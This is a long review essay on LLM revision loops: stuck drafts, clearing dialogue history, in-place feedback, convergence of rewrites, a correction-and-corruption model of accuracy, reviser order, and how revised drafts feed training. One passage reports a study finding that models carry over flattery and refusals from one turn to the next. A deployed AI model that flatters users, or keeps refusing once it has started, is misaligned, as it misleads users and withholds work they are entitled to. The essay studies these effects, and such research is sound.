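| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

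A weak model might fail because its initial draft is too poor for any reviser to fix. To test this, Jiang and colleagues gave different revisers the same initial drafts for 240 exact-length tasks. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 76.2% of tasks when revising its own drafts and 84.6% when revising Qwen3 14B's. Qwen succeeded on 17.1% when revising Llama's drafts and 15.8% when revising its own. Changing the reviser moved success by about 60 to 70 points, while changing the source of the draft moved it by less than 10. The source of the draft could still have a larger effect later in a loop, because initial drafts by different models may differ less than drafts that have been revised several times.

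Most of the loops that failed had produced the same text more than once. The next table shows how failed loops behaved, counting two drafts as the same only if every character matched:

| Pattern in failed loops | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended with three identical drafts | 55.4% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Ended in a cycle of two to four drafts | 13.6% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
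| Repeated a draft in some other way | 15.8% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| Never repeated a draft | 15.2% | 21.3% | 9.8% |

In the first pattern, the reviser receives a correct list of faults but returns the same faulty text, so the draft is a fixed point, at least within the eight revisions. In the second, the reviser alternates between a few drafts, as in the medicine notice that repeatedly gains and loses its caveat.

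Among exact-length loops still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repeated drafts were much less likely to succeed in the next four. After adjusting for the size of the remaining error and other features of the loop, Jiang and colleagues estimate that the odds of success for a loop with only repeats are about 5% of those for a loop with no repeats. When they continued 144 failed loops for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B as the reviser.

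### Deleting the dialogue but keeping the draft

These figures don't show that the repetition causes the failures, or that old dialogue causes the repetition. To test the second possibility, Jiang and colleagues took loops that had just repeated a draft and continued each one twice, once with the full dialogue and once with only the task, the current draft and the current list of faults. Both copies had the same settings and number of revisions left.

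They did this with 83 drafts in loops run by Llama 3.1 8B and 120 in loops run by GLM-4 9B. Deleting the dialogue made the next draft more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. The edits were also better, and more of them moved the word count in the right direction. Yet the final success rate rose by only 11 points for Llama, from 9 loops to 18, and 5 points for GLM, from 4 to 10. Even the Llama gain is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.064 on an exact test.

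Old dialogue therefore strongly affects the next revision in these models but only weakly affects whether the loop succeeds. One reason may be that the models revise poorly with or without dialogue. In a separate test of single revisions, Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for changes ranging from 10 words fewer to 20 words more, and the median change in length was zero, which suggests that such a model can get stuck even with no history.

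A smaller test varied how much of the dialogue stayed in the prompt. Starting from the same 60 drafts, GLM-4 9B produced a new text 10% of the time with the full dialogue, 25% with the last two drafts and their feedback, 52% with only the last pair, and 67% with none. The final success rate never exceeded 5%. Deleting dialogue also shortens the prompt and moves the current draft within it, so the experiment can't show whether the content of the old messages or their mere presence matters.

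When Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 868 drafts with three other models and three other tasks, the effect did not always go in the same direction. The first figure in each cell of the table is the change, in percentage points, in the rate of new drafts when they deleted the dialogue. The second is the same change, excluding loops that had repeated themselves at the first revision.

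| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 14B | Falcon-H1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in fixed positions | +17.8 / +25.9 | +2.2 / +12.7 | +36.0 / +37.6 |
| Words at sentence ends | −18.6 / −4.2 | −25.0 / +5.6 | −60.6 / −16.7 |
| Sentence length | +33.3 / +33.3 | −31.7 / +13.0 | +18.2 / +18.2 |

The second set of figures suggests why some of the first are negative. When a reviser returns the initial draft unchanged, the full dialogue contains the same failed draft twice. Deleting the dialogue leaves one draft and one list of faults, which is the same prompt that produced the repeat. The experimenters had turned sampling off for these models, so the same prompt nearly always produces the same text, as it did in 199 of 209 such cases. Keeping the dialogue helps in these cases because it shows that the last revision changed nothing.

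Without these loops, seven of the nine changes are positive. Jiang and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and some cells contain few loops. In eight of the nine cells, the change in final success ranged from −1.4 to +6.2 points, and none was clearly different from zero. The ninth cell, Falcon on sentence length, has only 11 loops.

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on logic puzzles, where the answer is a grid and a program can check every cell. At each turn, each model revised once with the full dialogue and once with only the puzzle, its latest answer and the latest feedback. The full dialogue helped all three models keep correct cells, and this benefit grew as the conversation went on. But it made two of them, Gemma and Llama, worse at correcting errors that the feedback had not mentioned. Clearing the dialogue to help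 a stuck model may therefore lead it to change more correct answers to wrong ones.

### Why old replies attract new ones

Language models are good at continuing a pattern from a few examples, and in a long dialogue the model's own replies may act as those examples, even when they are bad. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the next. They found that words in a new reply give unusually high weight to words at about the same position in earlier replies. Copying would produce this pattern, but attention weights alone can't show that a model is copying.

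They then limited how much of the dialogue the model received in eight simulated environments, including mazes, online shopping and games. Qwen3 8B averaged 54.4 points with the full dialogue and 64.9 with the last six rounds. It did best, at 68.9, when a program let the dialogue grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to one. Replacing the deleted rounds with a summary gave 68.8, so most of the benefit probably came from removing old replies. GPT-4o mini gained less from a six-round limit, and in two environments it did better with the full dialogue.

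Wan and colleagues also trained models to need less of this pruning. For the same situation, they generated one action with a long dialogue in context and another with a short one, and trained the model to prefer the second. This raised Qwen3 8B's best average from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 59.2 to 59.8. The method doesn't require scoring either action, but it assumes that the action from the shorter dialogue is usually better.

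Habits such as refusing to answer can also persist. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model that shows a behaviour in one turn shows it again in the next, and how often a model that doesn't show it still doesn't in the next. If the previous turn made no difference, the two probabilities would add up to 1. On one set of harmful requests, they were 0.90 for refusing again and 0.67 for answering again, a total of 1.57. The average total across six datasets on refusal, factual errors and flattery was 1.31. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like the smaller open models.

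Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that knows little about a topic will get several such questions wrong in a row even if it can't see its earlier answers. The effect weakened when they shuffled the questions, but shuffling breaks up runs of similar questions as well as the continuity of the conversation. A matched comparison, which asks the same question with and without the earlier turns, is necessary to separate the influence of the conversation from the model's lack of knowledge.

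### What near-perfect revisers leave open

The revisers in the matched-draft experiments are small models, and the strongest models rarely fail such tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol met every exact-length requirement in only 5.2% of its initial drafts but reached 99.6% within eight revisions. For a model like this, the revision path may no longer affect whether it eventually meets constraints that a program can check.

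The path could still affect how many revisions a model needs to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 63.0% of the exact-length tasks after two revisions and 96.0% after four, so under a limit of two revisions, a slightly longer path could end in failure instead of success. Jiang and colleagues stopped each loop at the first valid draft and did not compare valid drafts reached by different paths. They also did not delete the dialogue for any of the strongest models, so how much those models depend on it is unknown.

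### Editing the draft in place

The simplest way to escape a bad path is to start again. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model gather all their requirements into one instruction, and then to paste it into a new conversation. This removes both the old dialogue and the old draft, including anything good in the draft.

In-place feedback, the method Choi and colleagues propose, keeps more of the draft. The user corrects the faulty passage in the model's answer and deletes whatever depends on the mistake. The model then continues from that point as though it had written the corrected text itself. If the third line of a calculation has an arithmetic error, the user fixes that line and deletes the lines that depend on it, leaving the first two unchanged.

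Choi and colleagues compared in-place feedback with ordinary feedback on mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and logic puzzles, using five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini stood in for the human expert. In-place feedback did better on every benchmark with every model, and the models processed and generated less text.

An intermediate version of the experiment shows how much of the gain comes from the draft. In it, the model received the same corrected text in a new message, with all the old dialogue still in view. The table gives the share of problems solved after nine rounds of feedback:

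| Model and subject | Ordinary feedback | Corrected draft, old dialogue kept | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, mathematics | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, science | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

On the science questions, most of the gain came from correcting the draft. On the mathematics problems, more of it came from dropping the old dialogue and continuing directly from the corrected text. Both the draft and the dialogue can therefore hinder a reviser, and how much each does so varies with the task. GPT-5 mini wrote the corrected passages, and some of the gain from corrected drafts may come from its being a stronger model than those it was helping. However, Choi and colleagues judged only 40.6% of its edits appropriate with Gemma 3 4B on the mathematics problems.

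They also asked 15 people who had written papers in English to improve summaries of papers they knew. The participants rated in-place feedback above ordinary feedback on all five questions, and the difference was largest for how tiring each method was. They complained that ordinary feedback changed passages they had not mentioned and undid edits they had already accepted. They rated a version that offered both methods highest. Several restructured the summary through dialogue first, then polished the details in place.

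In-place feedback makes some orders of correction better than others. A user who fixes the conclusion and then an earlier step it depends on must delete the conclusion and lose the first fix. Working from beginning to end avoids this, and the automated critic in the main experiments usually did so because it was told to point to the earliest serious error. The method also requires a service that lets the model continue from text the user has edited, which most commercial providers did not offer at the time of the study.

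## Whether different paths end in the same place

Early revisions leave traces in the draft and the dialogue, but later rounds might remove them. If every version of a text reached the same final draft after enough revision, the order of the early critiques would affect only how long the loop took. A draft that stops changing doesn't show this, because a different order of critiques might have led to a different final draft.

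### Settling and meeting

A single trajectory converges if its drafts stop changing, or change so little that the differences no longer matter. Several trajectories converge to a common end if they start from different drafts and finish at the same one. A reviser that only corrects spelling stops making changes after one round on almost any text, but two different essays will still be different. Likewise, the report that opened with its main finding and the one that opened with an anecdote were both local optima, so a loop that reached either would stay there.

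Trajectories do meet if every revision brings drafts closer together. Suppose each revision cuts the distance between any two drafts by at least 20%. After ten rounds, at most 11% of the original distance remains, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. The spelling corrector lacks this property because it leaves the two essays about as far apart as before.

A reviser that samples its output may never stop changing the text, so checking whether two paths end in the same place means comparing distributions of drafts. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of repeated rewriting, that the distribution of rewrites among texts with the same content approaches a fixed target and that the influence of the starting distribution shrinks exponentially. The speed depends on the *spectral gap*, a number between 0 and 1 that is large when rewriting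 moves easily among the possible wordings and small when there are bottlenecks. The bound on the remaining influence halves every round if the gap is 0.5, but takes 69 rounds to halve if the gap is 0.01.

The theorem applies to each class of content separately, so it gives no reason to expect a medicine notice that has lost its caveat to end up the same as one that has kept it.

### Polishing an abstract ten times

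In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference over ten rounds. In each round, the model received the paper's title and the current abstract, but no earlier versions or critique. The instructions were to improve clarity, concision and style without changing the content.

| Setting | Returned unchanged at least once | Average rounds until then | Changed in the last round |
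|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 2.6 | 8% |
| Default temperature | 94% | 4.7 | 44% |

At temperature 0, all 50 abstracts reached an exact fixed point, where the model returned the text unchanged, but four still changed in the last round. The model must have edited those four after returning the same text unchanged in an earlier round. This fits Atil and colleagues' finding that identical inputs can give different outputs even at temperature 0.

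Wu and colleagues measured change by edit distance (the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced) divided by the length of the longer text. At temperature 0, the first edit changed 5.9% of the text on average, and the last changed 0.03%. They describe the process as relaxation towards a region of text that the model prefers. But edits this small could also mean that each abstract settled close to its original wording.

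A rough calculation supports this second reading. At the default temperature, the average edit in round t, counting from zero, closely followed the curve 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070. The ten edits on this curve add up to about 17% of the text, so the average final abstract was at most about that far from the original. Two versions of an abstract that began more than about 34% apart would therefore not normally end up the same. Different wordings of the same content can be further apart than that. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an edit distance of 68% between a text and a direct paraphrase of it.

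The edits were small partly because the prompt included instructions to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. Published abstracts also leave less to improve than rough drafts. Wu and colleagues did not directly test whether different versions of the same abstract converge when polished. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the final version in all ten trajectories it judged, so the abstracts may have improved without becoming more alike.

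In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) varied the starting point. They had GPT-5.1 improve the readability of 230 short Java programs over five rounds, including versions with the comments removed or the variable names made meaningless. The model made large changes at first and small ones later, whatever the starting version. However, the kinds of change differed between versions, and prompts that focused on naming sometimes made the model switch names back and forth.

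Peitek and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the model has an internal idea of the most readable version. That may well be true for layout and naming, but a model that sees only the current program can't recover a deleted comment that explained why a limit is 40 and not 50. Versions that contain different information can converge only if the model discards the extra information or happens to guess it.

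Some properties of a final draft may depend on the starting text much less than others. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) describes chains in which one model rewrites a text and passes it to the next, and tracks the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of the texts. The pull towards a common value was stronger for toxicity than for length. Fitting a straight line to the final values against the initial ones measures this pull. A slope of 0 means the initial value has no influence, and a slope of 1 means initial differences persist in full. The same method could show whether two orders of critiques lead to final drafts that agree in tone but differ in length.

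### Cycles and the loss of variety

Some trajectories never reach a fixed point because they alternate between a few texts, as some failed loops did in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues found the same behaviour in repeated paraphrasing. Eight models each paraphrased English sentences for 15 rounds, using each paraphrase as the input for the next. Although a sentence usually has many possible paraphrases, each new version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier.

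They measured this as 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. A text that never changed would score 1, so a high score alone doesn't prove a cycle. The evidence for a cycle is that versions two rounds apart were more alike than consecutive ones.

The cycles persisted even when the researchers switched at random among four prompts or alternated among four models. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more, but the cycle remained until the output became nonsense. When the prompt also included the previous version and asked for something different from both, the models moved to a cycle of three versions. Swapping some of the words after each round weakened the cycle more than replacing the same share with synonyms.

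The ten candidates that the researchers sampled in each round also became more alike as the rounds went on. This may be partly because the method always passed the most probable candidate to the next round. Choosing a candidate at random instead weakened the cycles.

A two-step cycle alternates between two wordings, so the result depends on whether the loop stops after, say, 14 rounds or 15. Polishing also produced strong two-step similarity in this study (0.86), whereas Wu and colleagues saw no sign of lasting oscillation. The difference could come from the newer model or from the instruction to leave good sentences alone.

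Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied programs that control an agent on a grid, written in a small language with commands such as "turn left" and "move forward". In each of 300 steps, a model received the current program and produced a changed version, which the researchers accepted if it was valid. The researchers did not select programs by score, so any narrowing in the range of programs had to come from the model and its prompt.

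They counted distinct programs and also distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but replace its particular actions, directions and tests with placeholders. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 50 prompts and three starting programs, 87% of the 150 chains visited fewer than 20 skeletons. The table gives averages for four of the prompts, each run 30 times, and for a standard method that replaces part of a program at random:

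| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Include "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Make "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Return a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Apply "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random replacement, no language model | about 270 | about 143 |

The number of programs and skeletons also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one skeleton in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons.

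A chain can lose variety and still depend on where it started, although Gurkan and colleagues call this loss of variety convergence. Their count appears to include the starting program, since one chain reached 301 distinct programs in 300 steps. A chain with only one skeleton therefore never left the structure it began with, and three such chains started from differently structured programs would end with three different structures.

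Trajectories can also separate when they start from the same text. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) ran pairs of loops from the same prompt, with GPT-4o mini extending its own output for 30 steps. About 35% of the undisturbed pairs ended in different clusters of similar text. Because runs from the same prompt vary this much, a 40% disagreement rate between loops from two different drafts would be weak evidence that the starting point matters.

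### When the starting accuracy stops mattering

For a problem with a right answer, the wording matters less than whether the loop ends with that answer. A simple model describes how the chance of this changes from round to round. Let p be the probability that the current answer is correct. The *correction rate* c is the probability that a revision makes a wrong answer correct, and the *corruption rate* γ is the probability that it makes a correct answer wrong. After one revision, the probability of a correct answer is

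p′ = p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c

Here p(1 − γ) is the share of answers that were correct and stay correct, and (1 − p)c is the share that were wrong and become correct. Accuracy stops changing when corrections balance corruptions, so that (1 − p)c = pγ. Solving for p gives the limit

L = c / (c + γ)

Subtracting L from both sides of the equation for p′ gives

p′ − L = (1 − c − γ)(p − L)

Each revision therefore multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − c − γ. If p₀ is the starting accuracy, the accuracy after t rounds is

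p(t) = L + (1 − c − γ)^t (p₀ − L)

Unless c and γ are both 0 or both 1, the factor 1 − c − γ lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the influence of p₀ disappears as t grows. In the terms of the rewriting theorem, the spectral gap of this model is c + γ when that sum is at most 1.

Suppose reviser A changes many answers, with c = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, and reviser B is more cautious, with c = 0.2 and γ = 0.02. Their limits are 66.7% and 90.9%. The table compares loops that start with every answer wrong and loops that start with every answer right:

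| Rounds | A, all wrong at first | A, all right at first | B, all wrong at first | B, all right at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 67.0% | 35.6% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 93.5% |
| 10 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 91.7% |

The starting point hardly matters after two rounds with A, but with B it still makes a difference of more than eight points after ten rounds, more than most revision loops run. A reviser that rarely damages good work also tends to preserve the effects of earlier rounds.

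Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this two-rate model with eight language models and eight sets of tasks. They estimated the two rates from a single round of self-correction, and the predicted accuracy stayed close to the observed accuracy over five rounds. They also varied the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 0% to 100% by choosing which initial answers were right, and accuracy converged to the same value each time. However, each prompt carried over only the previous answer, so older dialogue could not influence the results.

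The limit can also be used to forecast final accuracy. In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with the final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks and found an average error of 2.88 percentage points. The error was at most 0.1 points on three benchmarks, so it must have averaged about seven points on the other two. They found that estimates of the rates for individual questions were unstable, and used averages for each dataset instead.

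Those averages can hide a lasting effect of the first answer. If a reviser never changes its answer to some question, both rates are zero for that question. Accuracy on a dataset can also settle at 50% either because the reviser is right on every question half the time, or because it always ends up right on the same half of the questions. Two runs would get the same questions right only in the second case.

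Hard problems may need very long loops. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) took nine competition problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed to solve by majority vote over 128 attempts. A majority vote over many long, parallel loops of checking and revision solved five of them. One of those five had no correct answer in 128 single attempts, and the loops needed 80 rounds to solve it. The two-state model explains why this can take so long. If c and γ are both 0.02, the limit is 50%, but a loop starting from a wrong answer has only a 17% chance of being right after ten rounds and a 48% chance after 80. A majority vote can succeed even when the limit is below 50%, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

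More revision helps only when the starting accuracy is below the limit. *Correction and Corruption*, by Fernando Reitich, states this condition as c > γp/(1 − p), where c is the correction rate, γ is the corruption rate and p is the starting accuracy. The correction rate must be more than three times the corruption rate when the starting accuracy is 75%, and more than 19 times when it is 95%. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing Mistral's solutions. It corrected 32 of 81 wrong answers but lost 114 of 419 correct ones, so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. If those rates stayed the same in later rounds, accuracy would fall further, to about 59%.

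### Two revisers in either order

So far, each loop has used one reviser. The two-state model also predicts what happens when the revisers differ and someone has to choose their order. Starting from p = 0.5, A followed by B gives

0.5 → 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65 → 0.65 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.707

and B followed by A gives

0.5 → 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.59 → 0.59 × 0.7 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.659

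The same two revisions therefore succeed 4.8 percentage points more often when A comes first. To see where the gap comes from, write each revision as p′ = c + (1 − c − γ)p. Both orders multiply the starting p by the same number, (1 − c_A − γ_A)(1 − c_B − γ_B), so it cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. What remains is

(A then B) − (B then A) = c_B γ_A − c_A γ_B = 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.048

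The gap is the same whether the starting accuracy is 10% or 90%. It is zero when c_A/γ_A = c_B/γ_B, which means that the two revisers have the same limit. Rewriting the gap in terms of the limits shows which order is better:

(A then B) − (B then A) = (c_A + γ_A)(c_B + γ_B)(L_B − L_A)

The reviser with the higher limit should go last. Here B has the higher limit, even though A corrects three times as many wrong answers. A's high corruption rate would undo some of B's gains if A ran after B.

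Repeating the pair doesn't remove the gap. If the two revisers keep alternating, accuracy approaches 72.5% after B's turns and 67.2% after A's, whatever it was at the start. The result still depends on which reviser acted last, much as it did for the editor who moved back and forth between incompatible demands.

Ending both orders with the same extra revision shrinks the gap between them. A final revision by A leaves them only half a point apart, at 67.1% and 66.6%, but lowers accuracy in the better order. A final revision by B raises accuracy in both orders, to 75.1% and 71.4%, but most of the gap remains.

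### Whether only correctness carries over

These calculations assume that the second reviser is equally likely to preserve any correct answer, whatever happened to it before. That may be false, because answers that were correct from the beginning may belong to easier problems and so survive later revision more often than answers that a reviser has just corrected.

Reitich tested the assumption with two different operations. Mistral first answered 600 problems in arithmetic and linear equations, then answered them again after seeing worked solutions by Llama 3.2. Finally, Qwen 2.5 checked each answer and kept or replaced it. If only correctness carries over, multiplying the transition probabilities for the two operations should give the probabilities of moving from each initial state to each final one.

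Across three samples of 600 problems, the average discrepancies between the multiplied and observed probabilities were 0.023, 0.059 and 0.048. The largest discrepancy in any group of problems was 0.131. When Reitich estimated the rates from two samples and applied them to the third, the discrepancies rose to between 0.10 and 0.17. Weighting each starting state by its number of problems reduced them to between 0.02 and 0.03. Much of the larger error may therefore come from a starting state with few problems.

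Differences between problem types caused larger errors in predicted accuracy. In one sample, a single set of rates for all problems overestimated final accuracy by 12.1 points for linear equations and 10.7 points for the most complex arithmetic. Separate rates for each type reduced these errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points, and left errors of one to three points for the other types. The two orders of A and B differed by 4.8 points, so such errors could hide or reverse a predicted order effect unless the two limits were far apart.

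Reitich ran the operations in only one order, so the experiment tests the assumption behind the formula for the gap but not the gap itself. Running Qwen's check before Mistral's second attempt would provide the missing comparison.

The rates can also change with what an earlier step leaves in the prompt. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material written by Mistral, Llama broke 100. In a loop that keeps its history, the first reviser could therefore change the second one's corruption rate, even if the first one's draft was correct.

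A single label of "correct" or "incorrect" leaves out too much when a draft has several requirements, because it doesn't record which ones the draft fails. For example, a medicine notice can be too long or lack a required caveat. A reviser told to cut the notice to 100 words may always fix one that is only too long, but it never fixes one that only lacks the caveat, so it has no single correction rate. Recording whether each requirement is met takes four states for two requirements and more than a million for 20.

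With more states, the result may always depend on the starting draft. If the critic checks only length, a 100-word notice comes back unchanged with or without its caveat, so the two versions will remain different after any number of further rounds.

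## What revision order does to the training signal

Drafts from revision loops often become training data, so the order of critiques can affect what a model later writes with no critic involved. If a revision loop drops the caveat from a medicine notice, the omission affects only that notice's readers unless a developer trains a model on the notice. The model can then leave caveats out of other notices.

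The simplest way to train on revisions is imitation. The developer pairs the original request with the final draft, leaves out everything in between, and trains the model to make that draft more probable.

Preference training uses two drafts of the same text, usually an earlier one labelled worse and a later one labelled better. The pairs can train a reward model, which gives any text a score. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and changes the language model directly, by minimising

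−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the request, y⁺ the better draft, y⁻ the worse one, π the model in training and π₀ the model before training. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the better draft becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Drafts that appear in no pair do not enter the loss.

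In reinforcement learning, a program or model scores drafts or whole trajectories. Training then makes outputs that score above a baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable.

Tayal and colleagues arrange these methods by how much of the critique remains in the training data. Some training examples include the critique next to the revised draft, so the model learns how to respond to criticism but may also learn to follow critiques that are wrong. A preference pair records only which draft was judged better. If the pair consists of the first and last drafts, it does not show the order of the critiques.

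### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model revise its answers under randomly chosen principles. The model had been trained only to be helpful, and the prompts were designed to elicit harmful answers. It answered each prompt, criticised its answer under one of 16 principles the researchers had written, and rewrote it. It then criticised and rewrote the new answer, with a principle drawn at random for each revision. Four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts produced 731,324 revised answers.

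They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers to other prompts. Their introduction mentions only the final revisions, but their description of the method includes the revisions from every step. That description fits their later experiments, which compare models trained on revisions up to the first, second, third or fourth. So the training targets included answers revised under one principle as well as answers revised under four.

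Four independent draws from 16 principles can produce 65,536 sequences, about two thirds of which contain no repeats. Any four different principles are equally likely to appear in each of their 24 possible orders, so no principle has a fixed position. But each prompt went through only one sequence, so we can't tell from the data how another order would have changed its answer.

Order probably mattered little here, because the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content and many of the principles were similar. Using more principles did not noticeably change the harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues expected that more principles would make the answers more diverse, but did not measure this. The number of revisions had a clearer effect, since each round raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score.

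### Which drafts recent methods keep

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained a model to write its revised answer at the first attempt. The model answers a request, a larger model criticises the answer, and the first model revises it. Training then adjusts the probability of the revised answer given only the original request. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on

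A = R(revised answer) − average R(first answers)

where R is the score. A common alternative subtracts the average score of the revised answers instead. This fails when feedback works well, because revisions that all succeed are all exactly average and the model learns nothing from them. If each of eight revisions has a 95% chance of success, all eight succeed 66% of the time.

In a second method, the model learns to predict the critique of its answer. The table gives the scores of first answers by Llama 3.1 8B, without feedback, after four kinds of training:

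| Test | Reward for single answers | Reward for both drafts | Revised answer as target | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Rewarding both drafts taught the model to use feedback but did little to improve its first drafts, except on Binary Matrix. Song and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate only successful revisions, but this worked less well than their own method, which penalizes bad revisions.

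The experiment shows that training can turn a model's response to feedback into its default behaviour. It does not test order, because these loops had only one critique between the two drafts. If one order of critiques leads to a different distribution of revised answers, the same training should move first answers towards that distribution. This is an inference from the method, and it also applies to training that imitates final drafts.

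Other methods filter the drafts more strictly. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a loop of up to five revisions that keeps the final solution only if it scores higher than the initial one. That comparison ignores the drafts in between. In the earlier example of a report with two competing openings, the initial draft scores 0, the draft with only the anecdote scores 3, and the draft with both openings scores 1. If a loop produced them in that order, this test alone would keep the third draft and discard the higher-scoring second.

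Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, limit training to one round of revision instead. When a model fails most of its attempts at a proof, they turn the failed proofs into requests for a critique and a corrected version. These requests make up about 20% of later training batches. Failed corrections do not become new requests, so the model practises repairing its first attempts but not drafts it has already revised.

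A revised example can also differ too much from what the model would write. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on training with pairs of records of an agent's work, where both records reach the same final answer and the edited one is treated as better than the original. Most kinds of edit made the trained agents cheaper to run, but one kind caused training to diverge because the pairs pushed the model too far from its usual output.

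### Credit for the steps in between

A final score does not show which earlier draft or critique deserves credit. *MURPHY* (2025) describes a way to pass credit backwards through a tree of programs. The model writes several programs, then writes several revisions of each one that fails its tests.

Suppose a first program passes 20% of its tests and its two revisions pass 100% and 40%. Under the maximum rule, the first program receives the highest of the three scores, 100%. Under the mean rule, with no discount for later rounds, it receives the average of its own 20% and the revisions' mean of 70%, which is 45%. After training with the maximum rule, OLMo 2 7B solved 52.2% of the problems in one benchmark within three attempts, compared with 41.9% after training with the mean rule. Qwen3 1.7B solved 86.6% with the maximum rule and 85.6% with the mean rule.

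Under either rule, the credit can depend on order. If the report loop tries only the main finding first, the initial draft receives 2 under the maximum rule and 1 under the mean rule. If it tries only the anecdote first, the same draft receives 3 and 1.5, respectively. A tree that contains both branches gives it 3 and 1.25. These figures are derived, not taken from *MURPHY*'s experiments, where the branches came from different samples of the model's output rather than different orders of critiques.

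Training on the whole tree also takes a lot of compute, so one version discards groups of revisions whose scores are all similar. That version trained on 40 of every 72 programs, and its performance after three attempts fell by less than one percentage point.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the critic and leaves the reviser unchanged. The critic writes several critiques of each draft program, the reviser rewrites the draft separately for each one, and a critique is rewarded if the resulting program passes its tests. Training compares that reward with the average for critiques of the same draft. On a set of competition problems, the success rate was 7.9% without revision, 8.4% when the model criticised itself, 11.8% after one round with the trained critic, and 15.2% after three. A single revision broke a working program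 on 0.85% of the problems, down from 3.0% before the reinforcement learning stage.

Comparing critiques of the same draft matters because a critique's value depends on what came before it. Asking for the report to open with the main finding raises the initial report's score by two points but lowers the score by two points if the report already opens with the anecdote. If a trainer pooled those results without recording the drafts, the critique would seem worthless. However, Xie and colleagues reward a critique based only on the next revision, so it can earn full credit for a change that prevents a better one later.

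*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the same kind of matching for agents that use web pages. Each preference pair contrasts a good and a bad action taken from the same page state, so that training does not penalize every step of a failed attempt. *ReCrit* (2026) bases its reward on how correctness changes after criticism, and distinguishes correcting a wrong answer from keeping a right one. Training mainly adjusts the response to the critique, not the initial answer.

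### Preference pairs from two orders

A reward model can learn the wrong ranking even from correct preference pairs. In the report example, a loop that tries the main finding first (change 1) stops at draft 10, so its first and last drafts form the pair "10 better than 00". A loop that tries the anecdote first (change 2) stops at draft 01 and produces the pair "01 better than 00".

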